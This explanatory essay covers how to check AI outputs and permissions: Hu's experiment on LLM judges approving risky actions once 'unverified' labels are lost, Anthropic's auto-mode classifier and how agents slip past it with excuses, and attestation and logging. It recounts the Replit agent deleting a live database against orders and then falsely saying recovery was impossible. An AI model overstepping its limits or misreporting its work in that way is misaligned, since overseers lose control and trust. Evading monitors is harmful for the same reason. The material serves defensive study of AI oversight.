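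Treating the episode as an ordinary human failure may settle who is to blame, but it does not help a commander distinguish a checked report from an unchecked one. Analysts misread documents long before chatbots existed, and The Maritime Executive points out that companies using AI hold the person who delivers the work responsible for it. But US officials told CNN that no single set of rules defines how to verify AI-generated information before using it in operations. One source said the episode was not an isolated case. Veteran intelligence officers said the technology increases the pressure to publish quickly, and that younger analysts may be more inclined to trust it.

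Some of the press coverage lost details in the same way. Ynetnews attributes the account of the boarding party to all four sources, while Hindustan Times attributes it to two. TechRadar's headline describes the components of a weapons programme as "nuclear arms on board". This could have happened without anyone intending it, because summaries keep the main point and drop the qualifications.

### Hu's experiment with the word "unverified"

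In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) measured what happens when a claim of permission loses its status as it passes through a chain of language models. In the chain, one model proposes an action, a second summarises the proposal, a third shortens the summary for storage, and a fourth, which sees only the text the others pass on, approves or refuses the action. Hu calls the fourth model a monitor, but "judge" describes its job better.

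Hu wrote 40 risky actions, such as paying a $9,800 invoice that has no matching purchase order or giving a contractor temporary access to an analytics dashboard. Each depends on an authority condition, meaning that it is legitimate if the right person has authorised it. Hu also wrote 16 safe actions that a judge should approve because they are routine, such as restarting a test server that returns errors. Hu left out obviously harmful actions because a capable judge would refuse them whatever it read about authorisation.

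Eleven models judged every action with four versions of an accompanying note:

- no mention of authorisation,
- "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized",
- "this action is authorized", and
- "VERIFIED: this action is authorized".

The action was identical each time, and nobody had verified anything, even in the last version. For nine of the models, Hu recorded the probability each model gave to "approve" rather than "refuse". For the other two, which run on their companies' servers, Hu asked five times and counted the approvals. The table shows the averages over the 40 risky actions for six of the eleven models.

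| Judge | No claim | Marked unverified | Bare claim | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without the "unverified" mark on the note, Llama-3.1-8B approved 60% of the risky actions, up from 5%, and Qwen2.5-14B approved 98%, up from 9%. These rates were almost exactly the same as when the note read "verified". Both models treated a claim with no status as if it had been checked, which explains Hu's title.

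Five of the eleven judges responded clearly to the mark. The other six approved most risky actions even when the note was marked unverified, so their approval rates had little room to rise. Qwen2.5-3B, the extreme case, approved 4% of the risky actions when nobody mentioned authorisation and 99% when the note mentioned an authorisation but described it as unverified.

Qwen2.5-14B approved far fewer actions with the mark than with no claim. The mark may have helped it recognise that the action needed authorisation, which it could otherwise miss. But the mark also made judges less likely to approve harmless requests, and Llama-3.1-8B's approval of safe actions fell from 70% to 40%. Part of the drop in approvals therefore reflects general caution rather than sound judgement about permission.

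The bare note also omits who made the claim, so Hu tested the wording separately. Approval on Qwen2.5-14B was still 87% when the note was labelled "requester-reported", which gives the source of the claim but not whether anyone checked it, and fell to 16% with "UNVERIFIED". Llama-3.1-8B approved only 19% with the "requester-reported" label. For at least some models, then, naming the source of a claim is a poor substitute for stating whether anyone has verified it. An explicit warning reduced approval to zero on all three judges Hu tried it on.

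The effect was smaller on tests that other researchers had written. Hu added similar notes to 754 harmful requests from WildGuard and 250 unsafe agent actions from ATBench. Removing the unverified mark raised average approval from 23% to 30% on WildGuard and from 63% to 74% on ATBench. Many of these requests are harmful even if a supervisor agrees to them, so authorisation should matter less. Hu's own test set therefore shows what can happen when a decision depends on permission, which is the case that matters for a gate, but it doesn't show how often such decisions arise.

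### How summaries and memory lose the mark

Hu then checked whether ordinary processing removes the mark without an attacker. Five models each wrote 12 summaries of exchanges that contained a claim of authorisation marked as unverified. Between 10% and 13% of the summaries presented the authorisation as a fact, and 17% at least weakened the warning. The smallest model wrote nearly all the summaries that lost the warning outright.

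Memory tools, which compress a text into a short note for later use, did much worse. Hu examined 50 notes from each of five models, and the share that lost the status ranged from 36% for Mistral-7B to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama lost it in none of its 12 summaries, so how well a model preserves the status depends heavily on the task. One output shortened an unverified claim to an instruction to reset the chief executive's password "as per authorization".

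Two larger AI models, not people, decided which texts had lost the status. They agreed on 56 of the 60 summaries and 93% of the memory notes. A weaker model had earlier labelled 75% of the summaries as losses, so the figure depends heavily on which model does the labelling. The larger models' agreement is some reassurance, though both could have misread the texts in the same way.

Losses compound over a chain of handoffs because a later model cannot restore a status it never received. If each handoff keeps the status with probability *q*, the status survives *n* handoffs with probability *qⁿ*. If *q* is 90%, an invented but generous figure, the status survives seven handoffs only 48% of the time.

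To measure the effect on decisions, Hu sent the marked notes through one summariser and one memory tool before a judge read them.

| Judge | Risky actions approved, mark intact | Risky actions approved, after the chain | Safe actions approved, mark intact | Safe actions approved, after the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 81% | 43% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 67% | 53% | 100% |
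| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 57% | 0% | 100% |

Approval of risky actions reached 57% to 81%. With the mark intact, however, Qwen2.5-14B had refused every request, including the harmless ones, which made it a fail-closed gate but an unusable one. Averaged over the three judges, the approval rate was 29 percentage points higher for safe actions than for risky ones before the chain and 32 points higher after it. So the chain made the judges much more permissive but hardly changed how well they told safe actions from risky ones.

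The loss of the mark does not account for the whole increase. The chain also changed the length and tone of the notes, and under a strict test it removed the literal mark from only 41% of them. When Hu replaced the summariser with one that kept the wording in 98% of cases, two of the judges still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. Those summaries tended to present the authorisation as the main statement and leave the warning to a short sentence at the end, so a reader could miss what the warning referred to.

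Hu also took 15 notes that no longer gave the claim's status and added a tag at the end marking the claim as unverified. Approval fell by 15 to 27 points but remained far above its original level. In 11 of the 15 notes, the authorisation claim was also missing, leaving only the requested action, which the judges often approved anyway. Those cases are closer to failing to notice a missing permission than to accepting a claim whose status had been dropped.

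### Why telling the judge to distrust claims was unreliable

One remedy is to instruct the judge, but the results varied by model. Hu told six models to treat an action as authorised only if someone had verified the authorisation, and otherwise to refuse it or pass it to someone else. This worked for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, where removing the mark no longer raised approval. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing the mark had a larger effect than before. Llama-3.1-8B began to refuse many safe requests, even when the note described them as verified.

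Under the instruction, the judge must determine from a text whether someone checked a claim, but the text may no longer contain that information. If the status is missing, a judge that follows the instruction strictly has to refuse, even when an approval was genuine and only the record of it was lost, while one that follows it loosely guesses. The word "VERIFIED" doesn't solve this, because any model earlier in the chain can write it, and it appeared in Hu's own notes although nobody had verified anything.

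Putting the status in a labelled data field helps only if nothing rewrites the field. When Hu passed such a field through a summariser, one model preserved it about 87% of the time and a second model 10%. When the status was written in ordinary prose, the first model preserved it less than a quarter of the time and the second preserved it every time. Hu therefore recommends that the surrounding software carry the status separately from the text and give it directly to the judge. An ordinary program can copy a field without rewording it. Hu did not build such a system, and it would still need a trustworthy source for the status, such as a signed approval.

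The experiment has other limits. The nine models that Hu ran directly are small, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, and most of the eleven date from 2024. Hu also wrote the main test set by hand and gave the judges only two possible answers, whereas a real system might let them ask a question or look up the approval. Larger models may do better. But newer models are not necessarily more careful, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the newest of the eleven, showed the biggest change, from 6% to 98.5%.

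Hu's chains also started with a claim that carried a clear warning, and Hu measured how often the warning got lost. In the case of the ship report, nobody has reported that the analyst or the analyst's chatbot marked the conclusion as unverified. If neither did, a system that preserved every warning would not have helped.

### A record of what happened and an account of it

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies, even though he had told it to make no further changes without his permission. According to Lemkin's public posts, the agent then told him that he could not get the data back because no earlier version was left. He tried the platform's restore function anyway and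 recovered the data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would keep development and live databases separate. The remedy, as Replit describes it, moves the safeguard against this kind of accident out of the model.

When the database server carries out a deletion command, it writes a *record* with details such as the time, the command and the login that sent it. It writes the same details whatever the agent's reasons were. An *account* is a description that someone composes, often afterwards, by interpreting what happened. The agent's statement about recovery was an account, but it was a prediction about what Replit's platform could do rather than a description of a past event. The agent could have tested that prediction by looking for a backup.

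The difference mattered to Lemkin because, after the command deleted his data, he could have lost it permanently by believing there was no point in trying to restore it. The agent also said that it had panicked. That explanation was another account, and so is a model's chain of thought. Anthropic had based its July conclusions on chain of thought and later withdrew them.

An account stored in a log is still an account, not a record of the events it describes. If an agent writes "all tests passed" to a log file, the log is a record that the agent wrote those words at that time. Only the output of the program that ran the tests is a record of the tests. In the patrol drone's log, the satellite receiver's raw readings are a record of what it registered, whereas "inside the area" is a conclusion drawn from them. Without the readings, an investigator cannot repeat the calculation and has to trust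 the drone's conclusion.

Even a record can be wrong about the world, since a faulty receiver produces faulty readings. But errors can enter at fewer steps, and someone can usually examine the instrument that made the record.

### What a tamper-evident log proves

Investigators also need to know whether anyone has changed a log since the system wrote it. A *tamper-evident* log makes such changes detectable, usually with a *hash function*, which turns a text of any length into a short string of characters called its fingerprint. Changing even one letter produces a different fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find another text with the same fingerprint.

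In a *hash chain*, the program calculates each fingerprint from the new entry together with the fingerprint before it:

*hₙ* = *H*(*hₙ₋₁*, *eₙ*),

where *eₙ* is the new entry, *hₙ₋₁* the previous fingerprint and *H* the hash function. Suppose the patrol drone strikes a radar outside its permitted area and keeps such a log. The fingerprints here are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | New fingerprint |
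|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13:20 Radar detected | none | 4b7e |
| 2 | 13:40 Target outside area | 4b7e | 91c2 |
| 3 | 13:41 Weapon released | 91c2 | e05d |

After the strike, someone changes "outside" to "inside" in the second entry. Anyone who repeats the calculation now gets a different fingerprint for that entry, say 3fa8, which does not match the 91c2 stored with the third entry. To hide the change, the forger has to recalculate every later fingerprint, which anyone who controls the whole log can do in a fraction of a second. The chain therefore protects the log only if somebody else has a copy of a later fingerprint. If the drone transmits e05d to its base at 13:41, the forger cannot produce an altered log that ends in e05d.

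Suppose nobody tampers with the log, but a faulty position fix makes the drone write "Target inside area" at 13:40. Every fingerprint matches, including the one at the base, even though the entry is false. The chain proves that the entry has not changed since the base received the fingerprint, but not that the entry was true when the drone wrote it or that the commander's release was still in force.

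The chain also cannot show that the log is complete. If the drone never writes an entry about the people its camera detected near the radar, the chain continues from one written entry to the next. Deleting an entry later would break the chain, unless that entry was written after the last fingerprint the base received.

A tamper-evident log is still useful because it preserves what the system wrote before anyone knew how the action would turn out. If a ground radar later places the target outside the area, the drone's operator cannot secretly change the entry to match. But this protects only against dishonesty after the event, and the main failures in the cases above came earlier. The ship report was false when it was sent, and the Replit agent was wrong about recovery when it first mentioned it, so the log would have preserved both errors.

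### What Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes logging a legal duty for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 12, such a system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, which reproduces the text, the logs must capture events relevant to three purposes:

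- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification,
- helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on the market, and
- helping the organisation that uses the system monitor its operation.

The duty applies from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and parts of law enforcement, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. It applies from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so even in Europe it would not cover an intelligence report like the one on the Chinese ship. A software-writing agent like Replit's is not high-risk under the Act merely because it can delete a database.

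Article 12 is about traceability, meaning that someone can reconstruct what the system did. It does not require a hash chain or confirmation that entries are true, so a provider could satisfy it with a log that the system writes about itself, as long as the log covers the right events. That is a reasonable minimum, since an unchecked log is more useful to an investigator than no log, but a complete log can still contain a false statement that the system was allowed to act.

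The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as software that looks for a wanted person's face in camera footage. These systems must log when each use started and ended, the database they searched, the input that led to a match, and the names of the people who verified the result. The draft European standard *prEN 18229-1* (2026) has a section on each of these items. Article 14 of the Act adds that, with some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. European law thus requires a verification status in the log for this one kind of system.

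## What makes a second check independent

The EU AI Act requires two people to confirm a face match separately before anyone acts on it. If both look at the same blurred photograph, the second confirmation adds very little, because they may make the same mistake even if they never speak to each other.

An *independent check* is a second judgement that does not rest on the inputs, reasoning or interests of the first. Three questions help to determine how independent a check is:

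- Does it use other evidence?
- Does it reason in another way?
- Does it answer to someone else?

The table applies them to several ways of checking whether the patrol drone's target is inside the permitted area.

| Second check | Other evidence | Other reasoning | Answers to someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the same program on a second computer | no | no | no |
| Another company's program, using the same satellite fix | no | yes | partly |
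| Officer in another unit, reading the position the drone reports | no | yes | yes |
| Ground radar run by another unit | yes | yes | yes |

If the satellite fix is wrong by three kilometres, only the ground radar will reveal it. The other company's program could catch a programming error, such as two swapped coordinates, but it would calculate the same wrong position from the same fix. The officer has no stake in the strike, but he sees only what the drone sent him. Only a fresh message from the commander would count as other evidence of her release.

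### How a shared cause changes the sum

Suppose a gate wrongly passes 1% of the actions it should block. If a second gate is equally good and fails independently, both will wrongly pass 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, of those actions.

Now suppose that a tenth of each gate's errors have a common cause, such as a position fix that both gates use. These shared errors affect 0.1% of actions, and both gates wrongly pass every one of those actions. The other errors, 0.9% for each gate, coincide only by chance, in about 0.008% of actions. In total, both gates wrongly pass about 0.11% of actions, roughly eleven times as many as if their errors were independent.

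If *p* is the share of actions each gate wrongly passes, and *β* is the share of those errors with a common cause, two gates wrongly pass about

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

| Errors with a common cause | Wrongly passed by two gates | Wrongly passed by three gates |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.108% | 0.100% |
| 50% | 0.503% | 0.500% |
| all | 1% | 1% |

When a tenth of errors have a common cause (*β* = 10%), adding a third gate with the same weakness prevents almost no additional wrong passes. Reducing *β* to 1% would help much more, cutting the wrong passes of two gates to about a fifth. Designers rarely know *β*, though, and can easily assume it is zero when different people built the two gates.

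### Twenty-seven programs for one launch decision

Software engineers made that assumption in *N-version programming*, in which separate teams each write a program to the same specification and the system uses the majority result. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978. The idea came from hardware, where engineers fit duplicate parts because parts wear out at different times. But a design fault is present from the start, and *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that the benefits of duplicate hardware don't automatically carry over to software.

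In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption with 27 programs that students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program read radar echoes, checked them against 15 conditions and determined whether to unlock the launch of an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran a million more tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million.

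Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of tests. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 tests, and eight failed together in two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 127 such tests. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

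Some of the shared faults were mistakes in mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when a computer rounds the numbers. Others tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, but forgot to check for 180 degrees. Programs from the two universities often failed together, so a shared teacher cannot fully explain the faults. The most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the common mistakes. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Using different programmers therefore produced less variety in reasoning than the theory required.

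A second program would still have helped a great deal. On average, one program failed about 700 times in a million tests, while two programs picked at random failed together about 13 times. If their failures had been independent, that number would have been about 0.4. The figure of 13 may overstate the risk, because two programs that fail on the same input can give different wrong results, and comparing them would then expose the error. Swedish State Railways compared two programs in this way around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the results differed.

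Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and the researchers complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described it inaccurately. The researchers had limited their conclusion to one small program. They thought the method might still work, but could be less reliable than the theory predicted. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that more tests cannot settle the matter for the most critical systems. If two programs are allowed to fail together only once in a billion hours, observing that rate would take over 100,000 years of running time.

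According to Shape of Code, language models have made code so easy to produce that people are again experimenting with many versions of a program. Versions from one model all depend on the same training, so there is little reason to expect them to fail more independently than versions written by 27 students.

### Two kinds of sensor

In American missile warning during the Cold War, the second check used different evidence as well as different reasoning. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes how infrared satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor soon after launch and ground radars tracked the missile some minutes later. This practice is called "dual phenomenology" because the two sensors respond to different physical phenomena.

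Radars and infrared satellites also give false alarms for different reasons. In October 1960, before such satellites existed, a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack. An infrared satellite would have detected no rocket motors. Sunlight reflected from a cloud can look like a rocket motor to a satellite, but a radar would detect no missile there.

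On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American-Canadian warning command, showed a massive Soviet attack. The same attack appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. Test software that simulated an attack had sent its output to the live display. Press reports blamed a technician for loading the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that account a distortion, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

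Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command American forces in a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. According to a memoir by Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski was about to wake President Carter when he learned that other warning systems showed no launches. Those systems were the sensors themselves. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that the warning centre contacted radar sites, whose radars had detected no attack. After six minutes, satellite data had not confirmed one either, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*.

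The screens at all three command centres showed the output of the same simulation, so the centres only seemed to confirm each other. The radars and satellites were independent of the simulation because the false data entered NORAD's computers after the point where the sensors' data came in. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes the separate site NORAD later built for developing and testing software.

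The false alarms of June 1980 came from messages that NORAD constantly sent to check its lines to the other command centres. These messages had the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June a faulty circuit changed some of the zeros to twos, and Strategic Air Command's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles, and soon afterwards 200.

This time the screens showed different things. According to *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memorandum to President Carter, NORAD's own display received its data by another route and showed nothing. At one point the Pentagon's screen showed 220 missiles as having all landed already. Direct readings from radars and satellites, on the same boards as the computed totals, showed no launches, so the duty officers suspected a false alarm from the start. A random fault is easier to recognise than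 a simulation, which produces a plausible attack on every screen.

Strategic Air Command still ordered bomber crews to start their engines, even on data it knew to be ambiguous, because doing so protected the aircraft and was easy to reverse. NORAD then added a program to catch the fault, but on 6 June the same fault got past it. NORAD only then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. It also removed missile counts from the line check and set up a display of its outgoing messages, which it previously couldn't see.

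Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had never been close to starting a nuclear war. The political scientist Scott Sagan is less reassured. He argues, in the National Security Archive's summary, that the alarms could have turned out worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests. The sensors would then have detected real launches, which would have seemed to confirm a false alarm independently. This worry was realistic, since in March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one at first appeared to be heading for the United States.

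Waiting for a second sensor also leaves less time to respond. A Soviet land-based missile took about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one launched from a submarine could take much less. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, argues that the United States weakened the requirement for confirmation in the late 1970s, when its war plans began to include launching missiles while under attack.

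On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Its computer gave the alarm the highest reliability rating, but Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a malfunction. By his later account, he had no confirmation from other sensors, but this proved little at first because ground radars could not detect a missile until it rose above their horizon. He relied mainly on his expectation that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and on his doubts about the new system. No missiles arrived, and investigators traced the alarm to sunlight reflected from high clouds.

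The reliability rating came from the same system and the same satellite data as the alarm, so it was not a second check. A bright reflection can produce a strong signal, and therefore a high rating. Petrov's reasoning was independent of the satellite, though it could have misled him if an attack had begun with only a few missiles.

### The reference monitor

Evidence from elsewhere is of little use if the system can bypass the gate. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, the computer security specialist James Anderson described a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use a file or other resource. It has to meet three requirements:

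- The computer always invokes it, so no program can go around it.
- No program can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to verify by analysis and testing.

These requirements protect the gate but do not make its information correct. A perfect reference monitor would still enforce an outdated permission.

AI agents make the last requirement hard to meet. To determine whether "clean up my branches" permits an agent to delete a colleague's work, a gate has to interpret ordinary language, and the programs that do this well are very large. *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) splits the task. A language model converts instructions and the agent's actions into structured permissions and data flows. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, then checks whether the next action would break a rule, and a gateway enforces the result. Every action that could affect security must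 go through the gateway. The formal guarantee covers only the structured version, so a mistake by the language model during conversion can still lead to a wrong result.

FAVA made no mistakes on 190 scenarios with labelled records of what agents had done. On two sets of tasks written in ordinary language, it blocked 497 of 504 violations but also 69 of 72 harmless tasks. A gate that refused everything would have scored as well on one set and slightly better on the other. The researchers chose to block doubtful cases, and the result shows that much of the difficulty lies in interpreting the request before the solver starts.

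### A classifier that cannot read the agent's reasoning

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked its user before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an alternative in which a *classifier*, here another Claude model, approves or blocks actions. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands.

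Anthropic removed the explanations because an agent could get past the classifier with a plausible excuse, such as that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It removed the results because web pages and files can contain hostile instructions. In Anthropic's tests, a classifier that also received the explanations and results was worse at catching agents that exceeded their instructions. A version that received only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

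Showing a monitor the agent's reasoning can mislead it. A monitor missed one of Anthropic's incidents because it accepted the agent's own account. But the reasoning can also reveal a plan that no single action shows, so Anthropic regards monitoring with and without the reasoning as complementary. The two are most useful together if either can raise an alarm that the other cannot cancel.

Withholding the results from the classifier also has a drawback. If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier cannot distinguish an ID the agent looked up from one it invented.

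Auto mode works in two stages. A quick filter leans towards blocking, and a slower stage reconsiders whatever the filter has flagged.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower stage adds no protection against dangerous actions, because it reviews only actions the filter has blocked and can only lift those blocks. This makes auto mode less disruptive but also less strict. The stage also uses the same input as the filter, with a different final instruction. The 17% figure comes from 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

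In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. In one case, a user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history. Other evidence can help with physical conditions, such as whether a project is public. It helps less with the authority condition of what the user meant, because the classifier has to infer this from the same few words as the agent.

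Anthropic has since given the classifier more information that does not come from the agent's account. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier now receives information on whether a destination for code is public or private, and whether a command might discard unsaved work. Apollo Research, an outside safety company, tested the classifier before and after these changes with attacks designed to defeat it, some of which Anthropic never saw. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

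The same publication has data on whether people and the classifier fail independently. Each of 1,053 paid testers received one dangerous command among ordinary requests, and the classifier judged the same commands. The testers stopped 15% of the commands the classifier blocked, but only six of the 116 it missed (5%). Commands that got past one check were more likely to get past the other, even though one check was a person and the other a program.

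Auto mode falls short of a reference monitor because agents can read files and edit those inside the project without going through the classifier, and because nobody can fully verify a large language model. The agent and the classifier also come from the same company and the same family of models. In his essay for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli warns that safeguards built into a system "share the system's blind spots". Hiding the agent's reasoning from the classifier removes one source of shared errors, but both models may still have learned the same mistaken idea of what a user's words permit.

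### Clearance from one program to another

In a 2026 demonstration in California, the start-up Scout AI used a chain of language models to destroy a truck with an explosive drone. Jacobs retells WIRED's report of the test in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*. After someone entered a command, a model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and delegated parts of it to models about a tenth of that size on a ground vehicle and the drones. One drone then received "computational clearance" to detonate on impact, and no person intervened in real time.

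Clearance normally means that somebody other than the shooter has agreed to the shot. Jacobs does not identify which component cleared the attack or what evidence it used. If the large model cleared it because the drone reported finding the truck, the clearance only repeated the drone's own judgement. The clearance would have added evidence if a separate program had checked the drone's position by radar and the truck's identity with another camera, although Scout AI would still have been responsible for both programs.

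Scout AI's chief technology officer, Collin Otis, says the software operates under defined rules of engagement, but two programs can share the same rules without either having good evidence that they are met. The test used an unarmed truck, and the company estimated the system needed at least another year of development. Before deployment, a reviewer could give the drone a false position or a wrong identification and see whether it still gets clearance.

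## Signed evidence of permission from outside the agent

The published account of Scout AI's test does not specify which component gave the drone clearance. A signature would have identified it. An *attestation* is a signed statement by an identified party that another party can verify. The signer calculates the signature from the text and a secret number called the private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text. An agent can show such a statement to others, but it cannot sign one in someone else's name without that party's private key. A gate that requires a commander's signature therefore relies on evidence that the agent could not have produced itself.

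### One exchange, step by step

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, describe how one computer can show another what state it is in. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, published the document as RFC 9334. Of the seven roles it defines, three take part directly in an exchange:

- The *attester* produces evidence about itself.
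- The *verifier* appraises the evidence, for instance by comparing it with known good values.
- The *relying party* uses the verifier's result to make a decision.

Suppose the patrol drone's base will send a new target library only if the drone runs approved software. The drone is the attester, the base is the relying party, and a server at the software's manufacturer is the verifier.

1. The verifier generates a *nonce*, an unpredictable number that it will use only once, say 58213. The base passes it to the drone.
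2. A protected chip in the drone calculates a fingerprint of the installed software and signs it together with 58213.
3. The base forwards this evidence to the verifier without interpreting it.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the number, compares the fingerprint with that of the approved version, and signs a result.
5. The base reads the result, applies its own rules and sends the library.

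The nonce lets the verifier notice if someone who altered the software this morning answers with a statement the chip signed yesterday, because that statement contains a different number. It proves that the chip signed after the verifier generated the number, but the chip may have taken the fingerprint hours earlier, when the drone started up. The software could also change just after the chip signs. Birkholz and colleagues accept that some race condition of this kind always remains, and let each verifier or relying party decide how old a statement may be.

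Because the chip is part of the drone, RFC 9334 guards against self-certification by requiring that the measuring component be isolated from the software it measures, so that altered software cannot forge a good report. The evidence then depends on the chip and its manufacturer, not on the program under examination. The relying party also treats a device as non-compliant until it gets a valid result, so the gate fails closed.

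### Approved software is not permission

The drone's software stays the same when the commander withdraws her release at 13:10, so an attestation at 13:11 gives the same good result as one at 13:09. The attestation covers a physical condition, while her release is an authority condition. Birkholz and colleagues make the same distinction with laptops. A company may want only the healthy laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop from a particular manufacturer.

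Only someone entitled to give permission can attest to it. For the drone, this means a message signed by the commander that specifies the drone, the area, the type of target and an expiry time. The message is not evidence about the drone's software, which someone may have altered to ignore it. A careful base would require the chip's statement before sending the drone out, and the drone's gate would require the commander's statement before allowing a strike.

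### Code locks and coded replies

Armed forces required outside evidence of permission long before these protocols existed. A *permissive action link* is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon that keeps the arming circuit open until someone enters the right code. The soldiers who hold the weapon do not have the code until higher command sends it with the order. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which stood on allied bases under a small American guard. Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong entries.

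A program that checks for permission can have a fault that allows the action without it. With the code lock, the permission is instead a code that the weapon lacks and needs in order to work. Stray voltage, the danger at Goldsboro, cannot supply that code.

The lock requires permission from outside only if the crew doesn't already have the code. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set a similar launch code on its land-based missiles to eight zeros until 1977, so that every crew knew it. The Air Force has denied ever using such a code. If Blair was right, those crews did not need the code from anyone outside. Once a crew has a code, it also keeps working if the president changes his mind, until someone locks the weapon again or sets a new code.

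With identification friend or foe, the target supplies the evidence. When a battery sends a query, a friendly aircraft's transponder calculates its reply using a secret key shared by its side. The query acts as a nonce, so a recorded reply to an old query does not answer a new one. Forces also change the key, usually daily, so a captured transponder soon becomes useless.

A correct reply proves that the aircraft carries a working transponder with the current key, which is a good reason to hold fire. Silence is not permission to shoot, because a friendly aircraft can also fail to reply, as the British Tornado did in 2003.

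### Sealed records of who ordered an attack

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes a way to prove after an attack that a person ordered it, whereas a code lock acts before the weapon can be used. Gubrud and Altmann wrote it for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and other academics that wants a ban on autonomous weapons. Under such a ban, states could still use remotely controlled weapons, and the same drone could be either kind depending on its software. Inspecting the software would not help much, because armed forces would be unlikely to allow it and could load another version after the inspectors left.

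Suppose an operator orders a drone to fire at 13:41:05.

1. Her console saves a record of the moments before and during the order. The record includes what her screen showed, a video of her hands on the controls, the command itself, and codes that identify her and the responsible commander. Those codes could be in physical keys that the weapon needs in order to operate.
2. A "glass box" on the console, so called because its hardware and software are open to everyone, stores a fingerprint of the record and the time.
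3. A glass box on the drone registers the shot at 13:41:07 and also stores the console's fingerprint, which arrives over the radio link.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation later collect the fingerprints from both boxes.

If anyone disputes the strike, the organisation asks the state for the original record and checks that it matches the fingerprint, as with a tamper-evident log. A shot fired before the order cannot have resulted from it.

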